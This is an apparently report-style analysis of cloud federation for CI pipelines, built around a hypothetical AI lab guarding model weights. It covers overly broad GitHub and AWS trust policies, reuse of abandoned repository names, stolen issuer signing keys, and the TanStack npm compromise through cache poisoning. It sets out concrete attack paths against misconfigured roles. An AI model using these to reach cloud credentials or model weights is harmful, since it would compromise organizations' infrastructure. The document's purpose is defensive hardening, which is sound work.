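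Newer figures are scarce. BoostSecurity's 2026 article calls the pattern that admits a whole repository "extremely common" and the one that admits a whole organization even more common, but it gives no counts. Both claims are plausible, since both patterns appear in AWS's instructions and neither stops a build from working.

There is also little evidence that criminals were using the open roles at the time. Wiz's account reports setting up a decoy, a public repository that pointed to a deliberately faulty role, and nobody had abused it by the time the article appeared. One decoy over a short period doesn't prove much, and a targeted intruder would have had no reason to touch it.

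### What AWS now blocks

For GitHub, AWS's restriction seems to have begun before June 2025, the date often given for it. According to Wiz, AWS emailed all customers with faulty GitHub roles on August 18, 2023. It wrote again on September 6 to say that new roles had to include a subject condition. Existing roles would keep working, but the requirement would apply to them too from November 1.

AWS's *Document history for IAM* (the AWS service that manages roles and permissions) dates a broader rule to June 6, 2025. The rule covers outside issuers that AWS recognizes as shared, meaning that many organizations' tokens come from the same address. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) welcomed it in the Datadog newsletter *Malicious VS Code extensions, fwd:cloudsec is around the corner, and weaponizing Dependabot* as closing a whole class of vulnerabilities for customers of GitHub, GitLab, Terraform Cloud and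 other services.

AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists which token claim a policy must check for each issuer. This is usually the subject, but it is the audience for Vercel and Pulumi Cloud, which AWS added in August 2025. AWS refuses to save a policy that omits the required claim. This would stop a repeat of the GDS fault, because AWS examines the policy after Terraform has dropped the duplicate.

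Since May 2026, a GitHub policy can satisfy the rule without a subject condition by checking the claim that identifies a reusable workflow file. This check is sound if only the company's own repositories can use the file. If the file is public, strangers' repositories may be able to call it, so checking the repository as well is safer.

The rule leaves two groups of faulty policies in place, the first of which is older roles. AWS doesn't apply the rule to an existing trust policy until someone edits the policy, so a role from 2022 that checks only the audience can stay open indefinitely. For HCP Terraform, AWS also refuses to issue credentials if the role's policy has no subject condition, which makes an old faulty role unusable. Its documentation describes no such refusal for GitHub. AWS may have held back there because refusing would break the builds of every customer who still relies on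 a faulty role.

A developer therefore has to find its own old roles. Datadog Security Labs' *IAM role can be assumed by any GitHub Action* recommends listing every role in the account that trusts GitHub and checking that each policy names both the organization and the repository. AWS records the token's subject each time a job assumes a role, so the account's logs can show whether a faulty role has already let someone in. An entry with an unfamiliar repository owner is a strong sign of unauthorized access.

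Policies in the other group have a subject condition, but it is too broad. For GitHub, AWS rejects a subject condition only if it is empty or consists entirely of wildcards, so it accepts `repo:example-lab*`. Read literally, the rule would even allow `repo:*`, which matches every GitHub repository that uses the standard subject format.

AWS's web console requires the owner's name and does not accept wildcards in it, so an engineer who creates a role there can't make the similar-name mistake. But the repository and branch are optional, and the console fills each with an asterisk if the engineer leaves it blank. If someone at Example Lab completed only the required fields, the new role would admit all 400 repositories, as the deploy role does.

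## CI providers' shared issuers and reusable repository names

A trust policy that specifies the correct repository and branch can still give an outsider access years later if the outsider takes over the repository's name. This can happen when a CI provider uses one issuer to sign all its customers' tokens and lets new customers take names that old ones have given up.

### One issuer for every customer

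Companies that run staff logins, such as Okta, usually give each customer its own issuer address. A cloud account that trusts one customer's address rejects every other customer's tokens before it looks at the claims. GitHub Actions, GitLab's hosted service and HCP Terraform each use a single address for everyone:

| Provider | Issuer address | Default subject |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions, older repositories | token.actions.githubusercontent.com | `repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main` |
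| GitLab CI | gitlab.com | `project_path:example-lab/inference-server:ref_type:branch:ref:main` |
| HCP Terraform | app.terraform.io | `organization:example-lab:project:serving:workspace:inference:run_phase:apply` |

A valid signature from one of these issuers proves that the provider issued the token, but not which customer it was issued for. Only the token's claims distinguish Example Lab's jobs from other customers' jobs. HashiCorp's *Workload identity* warns that if a policy does not check at least the organization's name, any organization on HCP Terraform can access the customer's cloud resources.

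AWS's list of shared issuers also includes Buildkite, Codefresh and DVC Studio, a service for tracking machine-learning experiments. Each self-managed GitLab installation, by contrast, issues tokens under its own address.

All the subjects in the table consist of names. As GitHub notes in its documentation, the OIDC standard requires an issuer never to reassign a subject. GitHub's old format could not guarantee this, because once an owner renames or deletes an account, GitHub lets someone else register the name after a waiting period.

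### How a correct policy comes to admit a stranger

Suppose Example Lab's researchers once kept their tests in a separate GitHub organization called example-evals. A role let those tests read new checkpoints, and its trust policy required this exact subject:

```text
repo:example-evals/checkpoint-tests:ref:refs/heads/main
```

Example Lab later moves the tests to its main organization and deletes example-evals, but nobody deletes the role. Once GitHub releases the name, a stranger can register it and create a repository called checkpoint-tests. Under the old format, a job in that repository receives a genuine token with the subject that the policy requires, and AWS gives the job credentials that can read checkpoints, with both GitHub and AWS working as designed.

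*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) calls a leftover role like this a phantom cloud identity. *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (Mohamed, 2026), an article for Microsoft's customers, calls the reuse itself "subject recycling".

Renaming an organization can have the same effect. The company's jobs then present the new name, so engineers have to update the trust policy before deployments work again. If they add the new subject without removing the old one, the role still trusts a name that someone else may register.

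Deleting a single repository is less serious, because only someone who can create repositories in the same organization can reuse its name. At a large company, that may still include most engineers and any intruder who has taken over one of their accounts.

A well-known AI developer is unlikely to give up the name of its main organization, but it may well abandon names used by startups it has bought, by finished research collaborations or for employees' personal accounts. Any of these accounts may once have had access to something valuable.

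### How many policies trust abandoned names

Skverer works at Astrix Security, which is now part of Cisco. Astrix sells a product that tracks the identities software uses, including leftover roles, so it benefits if customers think the problem is widespread. But it can see the settings of thousands of cloud environments, which outside researchers cannot.

For every AWS and Azure identity in those environments that trusted GitHub's issuer, Astrix checked whether the owner's name in the subject condition still existed on GitHub. In AWS, 14 percent of the names were unregistered and available to anyone, compared with 24 percent in Azure. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted repositories under each deleted name.

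About 8 percent of identities trusted a missing name, and Skverer found no clear difference in this rate between old and new identities. This is odd because the owners of older roles have had longer to rename or delete things. Some of the names may have been wrong from the start, for example through typing errors or placeholders copied from a tutorial. A role that trusts such a name is just as open to a stranger who registers it.

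The percentages are hard to generalize. Skverer does not give the number of names the percentages are based on or say how many of the roles had important permissions, and Astrix's customers may not be typical.

To use such a role, an outsider also needs its identifier. Over six months, Astrix collected about 28,000 public GitHub workflows that request identity tokens and confirmed that about 10,000 of them used the tokens to reach a major cloud. Just over 13 percent of those 10,000 contained the cloud identity's identifier in plain text. The rest kept it in a setting that outsiders cannot read. The rate varied greatly between clouds:

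| Cloud | Workflows | Identifier in plain text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3,710 | 814 | 22% |
| Google Cloud | 1,789 | 514 | 29% |
| Azure | 4,794 | 45 | 1% |

Azure policies trusted abandoned names more often than AWS policies did, but outsiders would have found it much harder to learn which Azure identities to request.

Astrix also saw about 60 of the owner names in these workflows disappear from GitHub each month, some of which had belonged to large organizations. Skverer multiplied 60 by 13 percent to estimate that eight cloud identities a month became available to strangers through public information alone.

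This is a rough calculation, not a count of roles that Astrix entered. It assumes that abandoned projects reveal identifiers at the average rate and that their roles still exist, although some owners must have deleted theirs. But one name can have a dozen identities behind it, which would raise the number. Skverer describes no case of criminals using the method.

### GitHub's numbered subjects

Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub confirmed it within three weeks but did not release a fix until April 2026, 14 months after the report. The fix was the numbered subject format, in which a stranger who takes over an old name gets a different subject. The format then changed once more:

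```text
Original:    repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main
April 2026:  repo:example-lab-123456/inference-server-456789:ref:refs/heads/main
Current:     repo:example-lab@123456/inference-server@456789:ref:refs/heads/main
```

The hyphen in the April version caused the similar-name flaw that BoostSecurity reported, in which a stranger's organization called "example-lab-123456" could produce Example Lab's new subject. The stranger could have prepared in advance, because owner numbers are public. Example Lab's trust policy would have admitted the stranger's jobs only after Example Lab opted in and replaced the original subject with the new one. GitHub displayed the new prefix on its settings page and told customers to use it in their policies. If Example Lab's policy covered the whole organization, the stranger would not have needed a matching repository name.

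This was worse in one respect than the problem GitHub was trying to fix, because the hyphen exposed active organizations, including large companies that would never give up their names. An attacker can reuse a name only after its owner has given it up.

BoostSecurity's researcher tried registering such a name a few hours after GitHub's announcement, and GitHub allowed it without a warning. Someone else had already registered "aws-2232217". GitHub took the announcement down that evening but left the feature running until the next day.

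When GitHub restored the feature with "@" in place of the hyphen, it also moved the cutover from June 18 to July 15, 2026. Owners of newer repositories cannot remove the numbers. Older repositories that nobody has renamed or transferred keep the original format unless the owner opts in, for one repository or the whole organization. GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines, does not have the new format.

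The cutover protects many old trust policies without any work by the companies that wrote them. A stranger who registers example-evals today must create a new repository there, and its subject will contain numbers that aren't in the old policy. Skverer says abandoned names on GitHub need no further action once the fix is in place.

That advice is too optimistic. If a stranger took the name and created the repository before July 15, the repository counts as an older one and can still produce the original subject. A pattern without a slash, such as `repo:example-evals*`, matches both formats. GitHub changed only the subject, so a Google Cloud provider that identifies jobs by the separate owner-name and repository-name claims is still exposed unless it also checks their permanent IDs. Companies should still search their policies for names they no longer own.

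### Moving older repositories to the new format

Opting in protects an active repository if it later loses its name. Since late July 2026, Microsoft has recommended that customers move existing GitHub credentials to the new subjects. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* is more cautious. It says existing repositories will keep working, but each one that teams switch needs a matching change in Entra, so they should review their Azure deployments before switching many at once.

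On AWS, an engineer can avoid an interruption by accepting both subjects for a while:

```json
"token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": [
  "repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "repo:example-lab@123456/inference-server@456789:ref:refs/heads/main"
]
```

Once the repository has switched and a deployment has succeeded, the engineer should delete the first line. Nothing will fail if they forget, so it is easy to leave the old name in the policy.

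### GitLab and HCP Terraform

Skverer reported the flaw to GitLab on March 31, 2026. Within a week, a screening service closed the report because it considered the attack purely theoretical. GitLab reopened the report in May and released a first fix on June 1, the day Skverer's article appeared.

According to GitLab's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens*, GitLab now refuses to issue a token if the subject contains a path (a project's group and name) that a different project used before. The new project's owner can get a token by making the subject begin with the project's permanent number. An old policy based on the path will not match that subject.

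This protects old policies without making every other project change its subject, and it should also cover paths that changed hands before the fix, provided GitLab's records go back far enough. The drawback is that a legitimate project can inherit an old path and find that its deployments fail. Other projects can adopt the numbered form voluntarily, which GitLab's *Connect to cloud services* recommends for keeping cloud access stable through renames and moves:

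```text
project_id:20:ref_type:branch:ref:main
```

HashiCorp received its report in May 2026. By June 1 it had added warnings for customers who change an organization's name, but a permanent change to the subject was still to come. The warnings help because the person changing the name can check which roles trust the old one, but they don't address names that customers have already given up.

On any of these services, a company can avoid the problem by keeping the old organization, even if it is empty. If the company has to give up the name, it should first remove every trust policy that mentions that name.

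### If an intruder controls the issuer

A cloud provider cannot independently check most claims in a token, so it relies on the issuer's signature. Someone who stole GitHub's private signing key could create a token on their own computer for any repository, branch or environment, including the correct permanent ID numbers, without running a build job. AWS would accept the token for any role whose trust policy matched the forged claims. The thief would still have to learn the role's identifier and the subject it expects, but neither is meant to be secret.

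Someone who steals an issuer's signing key could gain access to the roles of every company that trusts that issuer, while a stolen cloud key gives access to only one identity in one account.

An intruder who cannot copy the signing key may still be able to make the issuing service sign false claims. This gives the same access as copying the key would, for as long as the intruder controls the service. Keeping the key in special hardware makes it harder to steal but does not prevent this misuse.

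An attacker may also be able to target the public keys, which clouds download from the issuer's address. Someone who can edit the published list can add their own public key and then sign tokens with the matching private key. GitLab's *Configure OpenID Connect in AWS to retrieve temporary credentials* describes a setup with this risk, in which customers who run GitLab on a private network publish its keys in a storage bucket so that AWS can reach them. GitLab warns that a poorly secured bucket could lead to the takeover of any cloud account that trusts the issuer. At Example Lab, write access to such a bucket could be a route to the weights, even if the bucket contains only public keys.

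If Example Lab ran its own GitLab server, it would no longer depend on a shared issuer, but it would have to protect the signing key. GitLab stores this key encrypted in the server's database. Anyone with full control of the server could probably issue tokens for every role that trusts it, so the server would need protection comparable to the weight storage's.

If a CI provider discovers that a signing key was stolen, it can publish a replacement, and clouds can fetch it without customers having to change stored secrets. But the thief's existing cloud credentials would keep working until they expired, and any permissions the thief had changed would stay changed.

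Tighter conditions on the claims cannot stop a forged token, because the forger chooses the claims. A developer can add a check that doesn't depend on the claims, such as allowing a role to read storage only from the company's own network. That would stop a forger outside the network, but it would also block jobs on GitHub's machines, so the developer would have to run those jobs on its own machines.

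### A separate issuer address for one enterprise

GitHub (2022) announced an option in August of that year that puts a company's name in the issuer address. For Example Lab, the address would change as follows:

```text
Shared:               token.actions.githubusercontent.com
Enterprise-specific:  token.actions.githubusercontent.com/example-lab
```

An administrator turns on the setting, registers the longer address with the cloud provider, and changes the trust policies to use it. GitHub says this helps ensure that only the enterprise's repositories can access its cloud resources.

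The main benefit is that mistakes become less dangerous. A policy that checks only the audience would admit anyone who can start a job in the company's own repositories, rather than anyone with a GitHub account. The stranger who registered example-evals would also be refused, because tokens from that organization would carry the shared address. But a role that still trusts the shared address gets no benefit, so administrators need to move every role and then remove the old registration.

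The longer address offers much less protection if someone steals a signing key from GitHub. Tokens for the enterprise come from the same GitHub service, and GitHub's documentation does not describe a separate signing key for each enterprise, so the safe assumption is that a stolen key could also sign tokens bearing the enterprise's address. GHE.com, a version of GitHub in which each enterprise has its own subdomain, gives customers separate issuer addresses as standard, but a separate address does not show that the signing keys are separate.

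### Breaches at CircleCI and GitHub

In January 2023 the CI provider CircleCI told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it, because an intruder had broken into its systems. According to its incident report, malware on an engineer's laptop had stolen a logged-in session in December 2022. The intruder used the engineer's access to copy customers' stored keys, tokens and other settings. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also extracted encryption keys from a running process.

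Customers who used federation had no permanent cloud keys stored at CircleCI for the intruder to steal. There is no public evidence that the intruder obtained CircleCI's token-signing key. But the intruder did steal encryption keys from a running process, and someone with similar access to a token service might be able to steal a signing key the same way.

GitHub's breach in May 2026 also began with an employee's device. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), the company detected the compromise on May 18 and traced it to a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identified the extension as an altered version of Nx Console. The intruder said they had copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which GitHub said was consistent with its findings so far.

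GitHub had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' own organizations or repositories, although some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from customer support conversations. It replaced its most important secrets first. On May 26 it said that it was also replacing the key used to sign GitHub Enterprise Server updates, and that the investigation was continuing.

That key proves that a software update came from GitHub. A different key signs build jobs' identity tokens. GitHub's statement does not mention the token-signing key, so customers cannot tell from the statement whether GitHub replaced it as a precaution. Nobody is known to have stolen the token-signing key or used it to issue false tokens. The copied repositories might still help an intruder if they include the token service's source code, which could reveal weaknesses, but GitHub has not said whether they include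 it.

The same campaign also reached AI developers. Notebookcheck's *VS Code supply chain attack hits GitHub, OpenAI, and Mistral AI* reports OpenAI's confirmation that intruders compromised two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from some of its internal code repositories. An intruder with credentials that can change code can alter what a trusted build job runs, and the CI provider will still sign an accurate token for that job, so the intruder doesn't need to forge one.

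## Restricting credentials to one repository, workflow and environment

Example Lab's deploy role needs a much narrower trust policy than `repo:example-lab/*`. GitHub adds about two dozen claims of its own to each token, and a policy can test several at once. Many of them don't help restrict access, such as the run's retry count. The others help only if an intruder can't easily make their own job match, which often depends on GitHub settings that the cloud provider can't see.

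### Deployment environments

A job that uses an environment has a subject like this:

```text
repo:example-lab/inference-server:environment:production
```

On its own, a subject claim that names the "production" environment proves only that the job's workflow refers to "production". GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* explains that if a workflow refers to an environment that does not exist, GitHub creates it without any rules, so anyone who can edit workflows in the repository can create one. If an engineer changes a trust policy to require this subject instead of the main branch, and nobody has set up rules for the environment, the policy becomes weaker. The environment's name replaces the branch in the subject, so a job on any branch can use it.

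The protection comes from the environment's rules, which GitHub applies before the job starts. A job that is still waiting for approval has not run any code, so it cannot request an identity token. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes two especially useful rules:

- **Required reviewers** must approve the job. An administrator can list up to six people or teams, but one person's approval is enough. A reviewer could once approve a job they had started themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced an option to prevent this, which an administrator has to turn on.
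- **Permitted branches** are the only ones whose jobs can use the environment. The setting "Protected branches only" has a trap: if the repository has no branch protection rules, it permits every branch. Listing the main branch by name avoids this.

Only the repository's administrators can change these rules, and by default they can also bypass them for a particular deployment. Example Lab should turn off bypassing, but an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account could still remove the rules. An administrator can also delete the environment, which deletes its rules. The next workflow that refers to the environment then creates an unprotected one with the same name, and that workflow's jobs have the same subject as before. Access reviews for the role should therefore include the repository's administrators.

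Cost may also be an obstacle, because private repositories can use required reviewers only with GitHub Enterprise. A startup on the cheaper Team plan can still restrict which branches deploy to the environment.

### Branches

The "ref" claim contains the full name of the branch or tag that triggered the run. It is most useful when a job uses an environment, because the subject claim then omits the branch. If Example Lab's trust policy also requires the ref to be "refs/heads/main", AWS will reject jobs from other branches even after someone loosens the environment's rules.

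Unless the repository requires reviews for changes to the main branch, a matching branch does not prove that anyone reviewed the code. For GitLab's hosted service, AWS can check a claim that shows whether the branch was protected, but AWS's table of condition keys lists no equivalent for GitHub.

### Reusable workflows

A company can write its deployment steps once, in a reusable workflow, and have other repositories call that file. Suppose Example Lab keeps one called release.yml in a repository named release-workflows, which only a small platform team can change. When inference-server calls it, the token includes these claims:

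```json
"repository": "example-lab/inference-server",
"ref": "refs/heads/main",
"job_workflow_ref": "example-lab/release-workflows/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main"
```

The repository and branch are those of the calling workflow, while "job_workflow_ref" identifies the file that contains the job's steps. A cloud can check "job_workflow_ref" to limit a role to deployment steps that the platform team has reviewed. An engineer who can edit only inference-server's workflows then cannot add a step to this job that sends the role's credentials elsewhere.

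The text after the @ sign identifies which version of the file the job used. If it names a branch, anyone who can change that branch can change the trusted steps. A caller can instead specify a commit, which is a fixed version. The platform team must then update the callers and the trust policy for every new release of the file, which seems worth the effort for a role that leads to model weights.

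The policy must still check who called the file. A deployment workflow typically downloads the caller's code and releases it. Without this check, an intruder who controlled an abandoned demo repository could use the approved steps to release their own program. GitHub's *About reusable workflows* recommends checking the caller's organization as well as the file. This blocks callers from outside the organization but still admits all 400 of Example Lab's repositories, so the policy for a powerful role should name the repository too.

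The similar-looking "workflow" claim is much weaker. It contains only the workflow's name, which anyone who can edit a workflow file can copy.

### IDs, runner types and custom properties

The "repository_id" stays the same if the repository moves to another owner. If Example Lab transferred a project to a university, a role that checked only this number would still admit the project's jobs. Checking "repository_owner_id" as well prevents that. Neither number indicates which branch a job ran from or whether anyone reviewed the code.

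Requiring "github-hosted" in the "runner_environment" claim stops jobs on Example Lab's own machines from assuming the role, which helps because an intruder might have compromised one of those machines. Requiring "self-hosted" is less useful, because the claim does not identify the machine.

Custom properties are labels that a company defines for its repositories, such as the team that owns them or the sensitivity of their data. GitHub's *Actions OIDC tokens now support repository custom properties* (2026) announced in March that tokens could include them. An administrator of the organization or enterprise selects a property, and every repository with a value for it then includes a claim such as this:

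```json
"repo_property_env_tier": "production"
```

A single condition can then replace a long list of repositories. But the claim shows only that someone set that property on the repository, so anyone who can set it can also grant cloud access, perhaps without realizing it. Another organization can define a property with the same name and value, so the policy must also check who owns the repository.

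According to GitHub, one advantage is that new repositories automatically get the right access. For a role that leads to model weights, this is a drawback because more repositories can gain access without anyone editing or reviewing the trust policy.

### What each cloud can check

The table shows which GitHub claims each cloud can test directly:

| Claim | AWS | Google Cloud | Entra flexible credentials |
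|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | Yes | Only within the subject |
| Branch | Yes | Yes | Only within the subject |
| Reusable workflow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repository ID | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner ID | Only for enterprise-specific issuers | Yes | Yes |
| Runner type | No | Yes | No |
| Custom properties | No | Yes | No |

In June 2026, AWS's table of condition keys listed nine GitHub claims besides the standard ones, including the account that started the run and the ID of the company's GitHub enterprise. A list from July also includes the owner ID, but under the keys for enterprise-specific issuers. With the ordinary issuer, a policy can still check the owner ID if the repository uses GitHub's subject format that contains numeric IDs.

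AWS can check the nine claims only when the job exchanges its token. After that, a storage bucket's own policy can check the session's subject, but not the separate environment or workflow claim.

AWS announced in February that administrators can also use the claims in resource control policies, which limit access across an organization's AWS accounts. Example Lab could use one to reject any GitHub token that lacks the lab's enterprise ID, so that a faulty trust policy in one account would no longer give outsiders access.

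**Google Cloud.** An attribute condition can test any claim in the token:

```text
assertion.repository_owner_id == '123456' &&
assertion.runner_environment == 'github-hosted'
```

The condition applies to every job that uses the provider, so Example Lab could use it for company-wide requirements like these and name the individual repository when granting access to a bucket. A role that needs stricter conditions should have its own provider in a separate pool. *Security Considerations*, written for Google's GitHub login action, warns that tokens from other organizations may contain the same values for many claims.

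Microsoft Entra's flexible credentials, which are still in preview, can test four claims: the subject, the reusable workflow and the two IDs. Microsoft changed its documentation in August. A GitHub expression must now test the subject and at least one of the IDs, according to *Flexible federated identity credentials (preview)* (2026). This is stricter than AWS, which accepts policies that rely on names alone.

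The requirement does not prevent other mistakes. A sample expression in *Workload Identities Github Immutable Subjects* (2026) checks the repository's ID but ends the subject with an asterisk, so it accepts every branch and pull request there. Example Lab's version should specify the environment:

```text
claims['sub'] eq 'repo:example-lab@123456/inference-server@456789:environment:production'
and claims['repository_id'] eq '456789'
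```

Flexible credentials work only with app registrations, so a team that uses managed identities has to match subjects exactly. Microsoft has warned that Terraform and the usual Azure command-line tools do not explicitly support flexible credentials.

### Customized subjects

If a cloud cannot test a claim directly, the developer may be able to add it to the subject. GitHub lets administrators set a template that lists the claims to include:

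```json
{
  "include_claim_keys": ["repo", "context", "job_workflow_ref"]
}
```

Here "context" means whatever normally follows the repository's name, such as the environment or branch. A job from inference-server would then have this subject, shown on two lines for readability:

```text
repo:example-lab/inference-server:environment:production:
job_workflow_ref:example-lab/release-workflows/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
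```

GitHub replaces any colon inside a value with "%3A". This prevents someone from creating an environment whose name imitates the rest of an approved subject.

Leaving the repository out of the template is dangerous, yet several samples in GitHub's reference do so. One uses only a custom property and produces the subject `repo_property_workspace_id:ws-abc123`, which a stranger could copy just as they could copy a subject containing only an environment's name. A template that contains only `job_workflow_ref` has a similar problem, because every repository that calls the workflow file gets the same subject.

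GitHub says owners of repositories with numbered subjects cannot remove the numbers by customizing the subject. This restriction does not protect a policy written for the shorter text, because a stranger can use an older repository that still has the original format. Example Lab should keep "repo" in every template.

An organization's template takes effect in a repository only after that repository opts in, and the repository's administrator can later switch back. This is mainly a reliability problem, because a trust policy that requires the exact customized subject will reject a job that uses the default subject. Engineers should add the new subject to the trust policy before changing the template, or the next deployment may fail.

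### Narrowing Example Lab's deploy role

Suppose Example Lab reserves the deploy role for inference-server and creates separate roles for its other products. It has switched the repository to numbered subjects. The table adds the restrictions one at a time, starting from `repo:example-lab/*`:

| Added restriction | Intruder it stops |
|---|---|
| Name inference-server in the subject | Someone who controls the documentation website or any of the other 398 repositories |
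| Include the permanent owner and repository numbers | A stranger who later takes over an abandoned name |
| Require the production environment, with a second person's approval and only the main branch permitted | Someone with one engineer's account who tries to deploy from an unreviewed branch or without approval |
| Require the main branch in the trust policy too | Someone who removes the environment's rules but can't change the main branch |
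| Require one version of release.yml | Someone who can change inference-server's workflows but not the platform team's file |

The finished condition is:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-lab@123456/inference-server@456789:environment:production",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:ref": "refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:job_workflow_ref": "example-lab/release-workflows/.github/workflows/release.yml@0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
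    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The long number after release.yml identifies the commit. The policy does not include the environment's rules, so Example Lab has to check them separately in GitHub.

An intruder who controlled both an engineer's account and a reviewer's could still get a job admitted by starting a deployment and approving it. A repository administrator could also get one admitted by removing the environment's rules and the main branch's protection, although the job would still have to use the approved version of release.yml. The policy does not reduce the role's permissions, so an admitted job can still assume the infrastructure role.

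### Code inside the approved job

These claims describe where a job came from and how it started, but they don't show whether the code it runs is trustworthy. If release.yml runs a build script from inference-server, anyone who can change that script on the main branch can use the deploy role, even if they cannot edit release.yml.

Since January 2023, GitHub has also included claims in its tokens that identify the exact commit of the workflow file. A policy can use them to check which version ran, but someone still has to decide whether that version is safe. The claims also don't cover software the job downloads while running, so a job that installs a sabotaged library can present a token that passes every check in the policy.

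## Untrusted code in trusted build jobs and on self-hosted runners

On May 11, 2026, an intruder published malware through a release job whose trust conditions were all correct. The job published TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. npm's trusted publishing feature accepts GitHub's identity tokens in place of a stored key. TanStack had configured it to trust one workflow file, release.yml, on the main branch of one repository.

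According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the intruder ran their own code inside the release job and used the job's identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, without stealing an npm key or changing release.yml. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), confirms that npm accepted the uploads through the legitimate trust relationship.

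A cloud provider would have been fooled in the same way, because a job taken over like TanStack's would meet every condition in the narrowed policy for Example Lab's deploy role. Requiring a person to approve the deployment might not have helped either, because the change that started TanStack's job was harmless and the malicious code was not in the branch a reviewer would have looked at.

### Three boundaries at TanStack

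Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository from a fork, their own copy of it. GitHub normally treats a job that tests such a change as untrusted. It withholds the repository's secrets and, if the author is new, waits for a maintainer's approval. But the `pull_request_target` trigger runs the job in the context of the original repository. It is meant for chores such as adding labels, which do not require running the proposed code. TanStack used it to measure how a change would affect the size of a package, which required building the outsider's code. GitHub held the ordinary test job for approval, but the approval rule did not apply to jobs started by `pull_request_target`.

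The workflow's author had recognized some of the danger and given the job read-only permissions. Those permissions did not protect the cache, where jobs save downloaded libraries for later jobs to reuse, because the runner writes to the cache with a separate credential. Jobs for outside pull requests also shared a cache with the release job. The intruder saved an altered cache entry and closed the pull request two minutes later. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release job loaded the altered entry.

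The last boundary was between the code being built and the job's identity. The release job needed `id-token: write` to publish, but GitHub grants that permission to a whole job, not to one step. The intruder's code took a token from the runner process's memory and uploaded the packages directly to npm, so they were published even though the job's tests failed and GitHub skipped the official publishing step.

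AWS would reject a token issued for npm, but the same code could have requested a token for AWS and assumed any AWS role that trusted the job.

TanStack had no alert of its own and learned of the attack from outside researchers about half an hour after the first upload. It considered itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, which attracted attention. A more careful intruder might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

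### Controls for each boundary

TanStack concluded that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it.

| Boundary | Control that would have broken the link |
|---|---|
| Outside pull request to the repository's own context | Build outsiders' code only under the ordinary trigger, after approval |
| Pull request job to release job, through the cache | Let untrusted jobs read the cache but not write to it, or build releases without a shared cache |
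| Code being built to the job's identity token | Build in one job, and give `id-token: write` only to a second job that runs no build tools |

The separate job is the most useful of these for a role that leads to weights, because it also helps when malicious code arrives another way, such as through a sabotaged library. Example Lab's build job would have no cloud access, and a short second job would deploy the finished package.

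This protects the role but not the package, because an intruder who controls the build can still hide code in the inference server, which reads the weights when it starts. Example Lab would therefore want to build releases from an empty cache, using exact library versions that someone has checked.

TanStack also complained that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases, and it considered going back to short-lived npm tokens with manual review. The review seems to be the valuable part, and npm has offered it without the stored token since May 2026. A maintainer can require a person to approve each new version with a second login factor before anyone can install it. Cloud roles have no equivalent step. A GitHub environment's reviewers approve a job before it runs, when nobody can yet see what it will do with its credentials.

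GitHub (2026) described this and other changes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, published in July. Two changes from June match the first two rows of the table. GitHub's standard step for downloading code no longer fetches from forks when a commonly abused trigger starts the workflow, unless the workflow's owner opts out of this restriction. Workflows with untrusted triggers can no longer write to the cache they share with other workflows. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) pointed out that many of the changes alter defaults instead of adding options, so they also protect projects whose maintainers never read the announcement.

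The new defaults leave some gaps. A workflow can still fetch a fork's code with its own commands. GitHub also added the safer download step to older versions, but a workflow pinned to an exact commit of that step won't get the fix until someone updates the workflow. The cache rule restricts only untrusted triggers, so a sabotaged library that runs in a job on the main branch could presumably still alter the cache.

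Companies can now also set policies on which triggers their repositories may use and who may start a workflow. For private code, Example Lab could ban `pull_request_target`.

GitHub is also testing a network firewall for its runners, which so far only logs outgoing traffic. A job that sent a terabyte to an unfamiliar address would stand out in the log, but an intruder who sent the role's credentials to another machine and copied the weights from there would leave only a tiny trace.

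### How well workflow scanners work

TanStack admitted that it had never audited its `pull_request_target` workflows, although security researchers had long warned about them. Several free scanners check workflow files for unsafe use of this trigger and for other weaknesses. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine of them on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

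To measure accuracy, the researchers checked 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses. Only four of the 54 had none. They then calculated each scanner's precision (the share of its warnings that were right) and recall (the share of real weaknesses it found). The two scanners with the broadest security coverage behaved very differently on the seven types of weakness that both look for:

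| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| zizmor | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| poutine | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The sample contained 71 weaknesses of those types. In round numbers, zizmor found 42 of them and raised 140 false alarms, while poutine found eight and raised six. A team that blocks every change until its scanner reports nothing would probably soon turn zizmor off because of the false alarms. Poutine would give that team false confidence because it misses most of the weaknesses.

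Results were much better for unpinned dependencies, which are references to outside code by a label that the code's owner can later move to a different version. Two specialized scanners, pinny and scharf, found 87 and 90 percent of these with almost no false alarms, and both can correct the workflow file automatically.

The study provides little evidence about the weakness that let the intruder into TanStack, because its hand-checked sample contained only three dangerous triggers. It also tested scanner versions from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most of the scanners took less than half a second per file, so a developer can easily run several. But a scanner that reads workflow files can't detect which cloud role a runner has or which internal systems it can reach.

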